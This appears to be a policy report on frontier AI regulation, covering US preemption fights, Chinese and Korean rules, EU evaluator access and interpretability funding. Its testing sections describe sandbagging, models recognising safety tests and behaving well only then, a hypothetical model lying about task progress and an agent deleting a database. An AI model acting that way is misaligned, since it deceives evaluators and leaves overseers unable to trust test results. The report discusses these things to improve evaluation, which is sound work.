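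In the spring, the Justice Department joined xAI's 9 April lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination". The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. Its intervention appears to have been the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

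No court ruled on xAI's lawsuit. On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notices, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators were already trying to amend the law before xAI sued. A ruling would have had little bearing on SB 53, which has nothing to do with discrimination. The bigger threat to SB 53 is probably the order's line about state laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

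The second means is withholding federal money. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. States on the list would lose access to the funds in a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme that are not used for building networks. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that agencies had not completed or announced three steps due on 11 March, including the list. Other parts of the order depend on the list, such as a requirement that the Federal Communications Commission consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the list's publication.

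The Federal Trade Commission missed its deadline too, but on 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement. The draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

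### The March framework and the bills in Congress

The order also called for a legislative recommendation, which the administration delivered on 20 March 2026. The White House's four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children or consumers, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "inherently interstate", or penalise developers for what third parties do with their models.

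On any natural reading, that would end SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The framework proposes no similar federal duties to replace them. It recommends that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, and it opposes any new federal body to make rules for AI.

Congress has been working on more demanding rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act, which combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. After seven weeks of feedback, they narrowed the limit and moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents to a new Under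 Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (Capitol Releases).

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one sponsor as saying that the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. That would cover well-funded laboratories that are exempt from California's heavier duties because they have no sales.

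As introduced on 23 July, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the same day. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

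Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace only weaker state laws. For example, if federal law required an audit every two years, a state could still require one every year. But if a state law had stricter audits and looser reporting than the federal one, somebody would have to decide whether it was "more protective" overall.

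The elections have changed the prospects for federal legislation more than the law itself. Democrats take control in January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse and sponsors have to reintroduce them. Some Democrats want to reverse White House policy. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Senator Chris Murphy's office, describes a bill he and Senator Brian Schatz introduced in the spring to repeal the executive order. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections, though she thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

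### One national standard or state experiments

Supporters of a single national standard point to the number of state laws. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to MultiState figures reported by S&P Global. According to the executive order, complying with 50 different regimes is hardest for start-ups. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* argues that a national framework would also help the United States compete with China.

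The argument that state AI laws burden start-ups is good in general but weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These companies also face three very similar laws, in California, New York and Illinois, rather than 50 conflicting ones. But the laws may not stay similar. California will review its definitions every year, New York's office can make its own rules and Illinois will have audits, so a company could eventually face three different tests of the same model.

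Members of Congress who wrote to the Commerce Department complained that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator". They have a point, since a Texan who uses a model shaped by New York's rules couldn't vote for the legislators who wrote them. National security strengthens their argument, because a state office can't easily judge classified evidence about weapons or foreign hackers.

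The main argument on the other side is that states have acted and Congress hasn't. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then replaced much of its own text with California's, and Illinois added audits. The federal bill now contains versions of both ideas. This is roughly how state experimentation is supposed to work, though it doesn't prove that Congress copied the states.

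Opponents of preemption also worry about what would replace state laws. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected that the June draft would take power from the states and leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* says the March framework gives few details.

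Nobody can yet show that any of the state laws has made a model safer. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect. The laws also aren't much of an experiment, because a developer that changes its practices because of SB 53 changes them for users in every state, which leaves no state to compare against.

The effect of a national standard therefore depends on which one is adopted. The March framework would remove the state duties and put almost nothing in their place, so it is hard to defend as a way of managing catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would keep most of the duties and give them a federal regulator. If federal law set only a minimum that states could exceed, companies would lose some of the uniformity they want, but a weak federal law would do less damage.

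### China

China regulates public AI services more than the models behind them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, however much computing power they used. The measures exempt research and internal use not offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under technical guidance from 2024, the assessment includes testing the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The guidance lists violations of "core socialist values" first among unacceptable answers. Authorities can suspend a service that breaks the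 rules, but most fines come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data.

Since 1 September 2025, providers must also mark AI-generated material with a visible or audible notice and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The dangers that SB 53 addresses are covered mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force. The framework's second version, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

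### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach, but its penalties are much smaller. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, the kind used in areas such as health care and hiring, and must label generated content. Developers of the largest systems must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act's enforcement decree sets the threshold for these systems at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and adds further conditions.

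South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The science ministry can normally fine a developer for neglecting its safety duties only if the developer ignores a corrective order, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

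### Which duties recur

| | Who has the main duties | What the public sees | What only the government sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** (AI Act and Code) | Models above 10^25 operations | Summaries of frameworks and Model Reports | Full frameworks and Model Reports | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| **California** | Models above 10^26; revenue above $500 million | Frameworks and transparency reports | Summaries of internal-use risks | $1 million per violation |
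| **New York** (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure filing | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **China** | Public generative AI services | Labels on AI content | Security assessments and algorithm details | Suspension; fines under other laws |
| **South Korea** | Systems above 10^26, with further conditions | Notices and labels | Results of risk management | 30 million won |

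In all five places, some developers must assess the risks of their AI and give the government at least a summary of the results, but the risks they assess differ. A model can pass China's assessment despite risks that would concern regulators in California, or could fail it over political output that would be acceptable there. Labelling requirements are also common, and the AI Act has its own version, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require labelling.

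Only the EU has anything like the Model Report or the Code's rule against proceeding when a model's risks are unacceptable. It is also the only jurisdiction in the table that normally expects independent evaluators to test a model for such risks before release. Illinois's audits will be the nearest American equivalent, but they are more than a year away.

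## Testing by outside evaluators and the access they need

Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets the same standard for testing systemic-risk models whether company staff or outside evaluators do it. Company staff can usually get the access they need to meet that standard, but outside evaluators have to negotiate for access, and how much they get largely determines how useful their results are.

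### What counts as an adequate test

The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test as the evaluators ran it. The Code's examples include large enough samples, statistical checks and keeping test questions out of the training data. Suppose a model saw 15 of 50 questions during training and answers all 15 correctly, but only 14 of the other 35. It scores 58%, though its 40% score on the unseen questions would be a fairer measure of its ability.

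A test result has external validity if it is a good guide to what happens outside the test. A model can do well on a biology quiz without being much help to a novice in a laboratory. Evaluators can check for this with a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Panoplia Laboratories ran such a trial with several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave the control group only the internet. These trials are slow and still rare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compared nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and found no new uplift trial for any company's current flagship model.

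Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can demonstrate it by having an independent group repeat the test, or by giving the AI Office the materials to repeat it.

The rules on elicitation are more demanding. They require evaluators to put in at least as much effort as the people likely to misuse the model, and to give it tools like those it will have in real products. A test score also means little without the number of attempts allowed. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 in one set of hacking tests on whether at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would pass 72% of the time by that measure (1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72).

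Evaluators must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on purpose. The Code suggests several ways to bring out hidden ability, including more computing time, better tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples the evaluators choose). If a company's decision to release depends on its safeguards, evaluators must attack those too.

The testing team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. A relevant PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field are all signs of a qualified person. The team also needs enough computing power and enough engineers to find bugs that make the model look weaker than it is. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum, though people often quote it as one.

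### When outsiders must test

A signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate its model before release, with two exceptions. The first is a "similarly safe or safer" model, which is also exempt from six-monthly reports. The second applies when a signatory searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

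The exception for developers that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one would have been easier to claim in 2024, when few organisations could do this work. By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together had named ten organisations outside government that had tested their latest models or advised on the tests, so a large developer's claim that it could not find one would now be less credible.

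An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. It's unclear how much paid work this allows. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the result. But it lists only CAISI, AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, which leaves out Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, three of the groups that tested GPT-5.5. Accepting a fee does not necessarily make an evaluator dependent, but a small firm that gets half its income from one developer would have trouble meeting the definition.

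Evaluators must have "adequate" access to the model, which may include:

- **Activations:** the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a text.
- **Gradients:** measurements of how small changes inside the model would change its output, which evaluators can use to search efficiently for weaknesses.
- **Logits:** the raw scores the model gives to every possible next token, including those it doesn't choose.
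- **Chains of thought:** including those that companies hide from ordinary users.
- **The version with the fewest safeguards:** often a "helpful-only" model, which the company has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Evaluators should also get relevant information, such as the system prompt and past test results. The words "as appropriate" qualify all of this, so a company can argue, for example, that a particular test doesn't require gradients. The AI Office can check what access outside evaluators had because the Model Report must describe it, unless the evaluators describe it to the Office themselves.

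A company must not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission, because it could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass. Google DeepMind says it doesn't log or keep this material unless evaluators agree to share it. OpenAI offers not to retain it if asked, but only where this is technically feasible.

### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access once the model is on the market. The evaluators get the most capable public version, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both where available. The signatory must publish the criteria it uses to choose among applicants. "Similarly safe or safer" models are exempt from this requirement too.

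The company may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, they must not deliberately:

- disrupt the service without permission;
- access or misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law;
- use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety;
- use their findings to threaten the company or anyone else.

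They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

These are stronger rights than evaluators usually have before release. Outsiders need OpenAI's approval to publish results from the pre-release period. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what its evaluators found and has the final say on the wording. Bug bounties, in which companies pay people for finding flaws, can be just as restrictive. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one in biology, but both require participants to keep their findings confidential.

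Measure 3.5 has a large gap for interpretability researchers because it covers versions of the model and their written reasoning but doesn't mention activations or gradients. Researchers who want to study a commercial model's internals after release therefore still depend on the company's goodwill.

### Three levels of access

The word "adequate" leaves a lot open to negotiation. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make it concrete by defining three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. They worked from published evaluation reports, existing standards, research literature and discussions with experts, and did not survey evaluators.

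According to the reports, most evaluators could only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought, and they usually had days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI assured it that its findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is useful, but less informative than seeing the results.

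| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Inputs and outputs, chains of thought, versions without safeguards | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the filters |
| **Information** | System prompt, topics in the training data, description of safeguards | Adds details of the company's own tests and the model's settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
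| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Might suit** | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |
| **Matching term in the Code** | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 2% of the time. An evaluator who can only collect answers has about a 13% chance of seeing no dangerous ones in 100 attempts. With the token probabilities available at AL2, an evaluator may be able to read off the 2% directly. Token probabilities help most when the answer is a word or two, and much less with a hacking task that takes hundreds of steps.

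Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three terms in the Code's definition of "appropriate" and treat AL1 as the minimum for compliance, so black-box access might be enough for a low-risk model. That seems too lenient for a risky model, because Appendix 3 requires "at least" state-of-the-art elicitation and names fine-tuning as an example, but evaluators can't fine-tune the model until AL2. Charnock and colleagues do warn that meeting "best practice" isn't necessarily enough to comply, and that the Code is open to interpretation.

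Part of AL1, the supposed minimum, was also still an aspiration in January 2026. The Code defines best practice as what developers accept among themselves, yet the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far fewer than 20 business days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published the same month, likewise describes access as often black-box and dependent on the developer's discretion, and includes tests by CAISI and AISI among its examples of deeper access.

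### The security objection

Companies have good reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and someone with activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack. Details of how the safety filters fail would help anyone trying to get past them. Apollo Research has also tested recent models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and its staff can't entirely forget what they learned at one company when they work with the next.

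The main technical answer is "structured access", in which the parameters stay on the developer's servers and evaluators send instructions through a controlled interface. For example, they might ask for the activations at one layer on 500 prompts and receive only those numbers. This makes stealing the whole model much harder, but the numbers still carry information, so the developer may want to limit how many it releases. The Code lists limits on output as a protection against theft. A test that needs gradients for a million prompts could exceed such a limit.

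Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, go further by letting the evaluator's test and the developer's model run together without either side seeing the other's secrets. At present, everyone involved has to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a company prove that it ran a particular test on a particular model without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues think that tools like these must become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale.

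Cruder methods already work in other industries. Companies can have evaluators work in a secure room, give them accounts that expire, log everything they do and have them sign confidentiality agreements. The Code also calls for background checks on contractors who might access unreleased parameters. These measures take staff time, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

The security objection is fairly weak against AL2. OpenAI's guides for developers already covered fine-tuning and token probabilities in 2023, although an evaluator would want to fine-tune without the usual filters. It is stronger against AL3. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed commercial model, and most of the evidence that such access uncovers hidden behaviour came from models anyone can download. A few trials on closed models would tell companies and regulators more about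 both the benefits and the leaks than further argument will. (What researchers can learn from a model's internals is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### What 300 clean runs show

Even with good access, evaluators can run only a limited number of tests. Suppose outsiders try 300 times to get dangerous hacking help from the model built by Heron, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, and the safeguards hold every time. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean ones is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%.

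The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the evaluators would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of seeing no failures. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately this bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Heron's framework allows a failure rate of up to 10% under attack, so 300 clean runs are more than enough, at least for the kinds of attack the evaluators tried. If the limit were 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

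The runs also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If the evaluators ran each of 30 prompts ten times, and each prompt either always works or never does, they have only 30 independent results. The upper bound is then about 10%, which is Heron's limit.

A 1% failure rate could still be dangerous, because someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past the safeguards at least once. Heron might need to limit repeated attempts or ban users who make them, and its evaluators should test those measures too.

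The 300 runs also don't show that the model is below a risk tier. The Code's tiers depend on what a model can do, and safeguards that work well will hide this. To place the model in a tier, evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards. If that version also failed all 300 attempts at a type of hacking task, its success rate would probably be below 1% with those tools and that much effort. With better software, it might be 20%. The 3/n rule accounts for bad luck in sampling but not for weak elicitation, which is one reason the Code requires a safety margin.

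The calculation changes again if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises the test in a share *r* of the runs and always behaves well in those runs. The 1% upper bound applies to the average over all the runs, so the failure rate when the model *doesn't* recognise a test could be as high as 1%/(1 − *r*). That is 5% if *r* is 80%, and about 100% if *r* is 99%, in which case the evaluators have learned almost nothing about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Adding more runs won't help if the model recognises every test.

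OpenAI has found that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a December 2026 item in *AI safety* on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, which credits The Decoder. Apollo Research had already suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might be partly due to its awareness of being tested.

Evaluators can search the chain of thought for signs that the model suspects a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing so, so this gives a low estimate of *r*. They can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI, for instance, replays real internal coding tasks with simulated tool responses. Activations might also help, since a probe could detect sandbagging that the text doesn't show. This is probably the best argument for AL3, because more black-box testing can't fix the problem.

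### How developers compare

The Future of Life Institute published its comparison in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. The comparison covers models that the leading companies have since replaced, and it relies on public documents and on survey answers from five companies, which the institute can't verify.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
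| **OpenAI** (GPT-5.5) | CAISI, AISI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Helpful-only or base model; chains of thought on request | Two to three weeks |
| **Google DeepMind** (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | Two to three weeks |
| **Anthropic** (Claude Opus 4.7) | AISI | Pre-release versions with full chains of thought | Not specified |
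| **Meta** (Muse Spark) | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | Helpful-only or base model | Not specified |
| **Z.ai** (GLM-5) | None | None | None |
| **xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral** | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Three weeks is a clear improvement on the few days some evaluators had in 2025, but it is at most 15 business days, and it was the longest period either company reported. None of the companies described giving outsiders gradients or activations, so the deepest model access in the table is still roughly AL1. OpenAI did give AISI extra help, including prototype safeguards and the chains of thought of the models that monitor for misuse.

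Meta finished its external tests before its staff started using the model widely, but OpenAI finished only after its staff had started using theirs. Testing late is a problem if the main worry is loss of control, because a model with access to a company's code and computers could do damage before any customer uses it.

The silence of xAI and Mistral is harder to interpret. Both have signed the Code's safety chapter, but a model may fall under one of the exceptions, which the company would explain in a Model Report that the public doesn't see. Z.ai, which hasn't signed, told the institute that it had commissioned no external testing before release.

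The institute's panel of seven experts gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a category that also includes internal testing. Meta got a D+, xAI a D− and the other four an F. The panel graded by judgement, without fixed weights, so the facts in the table are more useful than small differences between grades.

Almost all the outside work in the table tests the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a "robustness" assessment, in which outsiders apply their own methods. It uses "confirmation" for work in which outsiders check whether the developer ran its own tests properly and drew the right conclusions. The institute found no mention of an independent confirmation review for any of the nine flagship models. Such a review would often be cheaper than a new round of testing, and it would catch errors that a fresh test might miss, such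 as a bug that made the model look weak.

American rules are moving towards outside checks of this sort. Under the Illinois law, auditors will examine whether a large developer has met its duties under the state's framework rules. They will see unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Those audits don't start until 2028, but the White House may bring in outside audits sooner. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that its "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. News of the deadline came in the first week of December, which leaves developers about four weeks to find an auditor, roughly the time the Code suggests for a single public call for evaluators. The paper also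 describes three federal bills that would set up a government evaluation regime with the power to block dangerous models.

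## What governments ask of interpretability researchers

Outside evaluators mostly judge a model by its behavior. Governments would also like that behavior explained, but an explanation can mean three different things. Someone refused a loan wants to know the reason. The bank employee using the model needs to know how far to trust its output. A regulator worried about a dangerous model wants to know which mechanism inside it causes the danger.

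European law already addresses the applicant's and the employee's questions. Interpretability researchers mostly work on the regulator's question, which none of the laws described so far requires developers to answer. Governments have approached it mainly by funding research.

### Three requests for an explanation

The applicant's right to an explanation is the oldest. Since 2018 the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by purely automated means. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula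 would not qualify. It said that telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system, such as one used in credit or hiring, for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. People who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

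Article 13 benefits the bank employee. It requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Much of this duty is to provide good instructions, which cover how accurate the system is, when it is likely to fail and how people should supervise it. Article 13 is among the high-risk duties that the Commission proposed to postpone.

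A bank could probably meet both duties without anyone understanding the model's internals. It could change one input at a time and rerun the model, and it might find that the applicant would have got the loan with €300 more in monthly income. That can be a true and useful explanation.

The regulator's question needs different evidence. Suppose a model lies about its progress in 40 of 100 test tasks, and a researcher finds a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever it lies. The pattern could be a by-product, so the researcher suppresses it and runs the tasks again. If the model now lies in only 3 tasks, while suppressing an unrelated pattern of the same strength leaves the figure near 40, the original pattern is probably part of the cause. The researcher also has to check that the model can still do the tasks and that the result holds on new ones. (How far a regulator could rely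 on such a result is a matter for the next section.)

### How the Code treats a model's internals

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists examples of evaluation methods, including question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, human uplift studies and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. Interpretability isn't among the examples, and an evaluator could use every listed method without looking inside the model.

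The safety chapter also mentions model internals elsewhere. Evaluators should get access to activations and gradients where appropriate. A "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" counts as a possible source of systemic risk, so companies have to consider it when they identify a model's risks. The Model Report should also note if a model's chain of thought has become less legible.

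The Code discusses written reasoning more than activations. Companies can filter out training data that might make a model's reasoning text unfaithful, and the Code lists new ways of making that text transparent as a possible safeguard. The glossary also suggests using reasoning traces to show that an evaluation is accurate, if the traces are readable to evaluators and represent the model's "inner workings".

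Interpretability researchers can help companies meet that last condition. To show that the text matches the model's inner workings, a company needs evidence beyond the text itself, such as experiments that alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or a study of the activations.

The AI Office's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also omits interpretability from the corresponding list of methods, so the drafters did not cut it between that draft and the final version. The second draft already lists lack of explainability as a source of risk. If anything, the final text goes slightly further, because it adds reasoning traces to the examples of how to show accuracy.

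The definition of "state of the art" changed too. In the second draft, an evaluation method qualified if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best indicators available. The final text refers to "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", so a new method no longer needs most researchers' acceptance to qualify.

This could matter a great deal because signatories must use evaluations that are at least state of the art. If several groups found that a probe reliably exposed models that were hiding dangerous abilities from behavioural tests, the AI Office could argue that the existing Code required companies to use it. The Code encourages companies to advance the state of the art but sets no target for research on model internals, so someone else may have to develop the probe first.

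### The American research programme

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes the inner workings of advanced models as poorly understood, and treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It calls for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) as partners. It also recommends making these subjects a priority in the next national strategy for AI research.

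The resulting programme is called AI Forge. Its June 2026 guide for university teams, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets out five challenges in interpretability. DARPA argues that industry neglects problems of this kind because they have no immediate commercial payoff. Eight leading AI companies nevertheless helped choose the challenges, agreeing on them with chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies at a workshop in January 2026.

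DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making "the behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans". As a result, some of the challenges have little to do with a model's internal computations.

**Finding causes** is the challenge closest to the regulator's question. Many current methods show only that some feature was correlated with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms caused the decision, how they will behave under stress and how they change while the system is running. Academic researchers have produced proofs of concept, but operators need methods that work on full-scale systems in the field. With such methods, an operator could predict failures. For example, they might discover that a model reading satellite images relies on shadows and will therefore do badly at noon. DARPA adds that the same tools might extract new ideas from models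 trained on scientific data.

**Tracing failures that build up slowly.** An AI system may fail because of a small event much earlier, an outside input or a gradual drift in its behaviour. Researchers must trace these failures without access to the model's internals, and current black-box methods are designed for short interactions. One such method replays the episode with one step changed. Testing every step of a 200-step episode this way, with 50 replays for each change, takes 10,000 runs. If the failure needed two steps to go wrong together, testing every pair would take nearly a million. DARPA wants tools that monitor a system continuously, detect important failures and keep verifiable records, so that investigators can find the cause and assign responsibility.

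**Automating explanations.** Interpretability often depends on experts who study one model at a time, which won't work for many large models used in many settings. But an automated system could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much. DARPA therefore wants continuous checks that automatic explanations are true. It also wants the explanations to suit the reader and to cover images, audio and other sensor data as well as text. Such explanations are close to what Article 13 is meant to give the bank employee, though for much more complicated systems.

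**Explaining agents.** An AI agent sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory, often over hundreds of steps. If a coding agent deletes a database, the log shows the deletion but may not show why. The agent could have misunderstood its goal, made a bad plan or relied on a false note it had saved hours earlier. Methods that explain a single word of output can't easily distinguish between these causes. A good method would reconstruct the agent's internal state, show how far ahead it was planning and produce hypotheses that investigators could test. It might also trace odd behaviour to a particular part of training.

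**Checking scientific work.** The last challenge is evaluating AI systems that know more than the experts checking them. Standard benchmarks are too narrow for open-ended research, where results may take years to confirm and experts may disagree. DARPA wants "evidence packages" that identify errors and combine uncertain human and AI judgements into a credible assessment. It also wants ways to test any automated judges involved. This problem is important, but most researchers wouldn't call it interpretability.

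AI Forge's other two research areas are AI control (keeping systems within their operators' intentions) and adversarial robustness (keeping systems working under deliberate attack).

The guide calls for rigorous interpretability benchmarks but provides none and sets no numerical targets. That may be reasonable for early research, but it will make it harder to tell whether a project has succeeded.

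DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and the second set differs considerably from the first. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, lists only two interpretability challenges for the new round: predicting failures as they emerge, and establishing what caused them. Checking scientific work has moved to a new research area called AI assurance. Automated explanations and agents no longer have interpretability challenges of their own. The narrower list focuses better on what an operator or accident investigator would need, but universities that built a team around one of the old topics may have to change their plans.

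### What governments have funded

In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge told universities to expect projects lasting up to a year and worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. Each university could send one response to the request for information. DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses.

The first round offered less than the announcement suggested. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a cap of $1.5 million per project, which includes labour and overheads; computing is budgeted separately. A university could submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. The programme's governing council chooses some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners. They have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council.

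In August 2026 the platform listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. DARPA doesn't seem to have announced any awards since, so AI Forge has yet to show that it can produce useful research, let alone get it to regulators.

DARPA said it expected to make "several" awards, so even when the money arrives, it will fund few of the listed institutions. If DARPA made six awards in the first round, fewer than one in twenty of those institutions would get one, and the total cost would be at most $9 million. At least nine of the round's 15 challenges (five in each research area) would get no funding.

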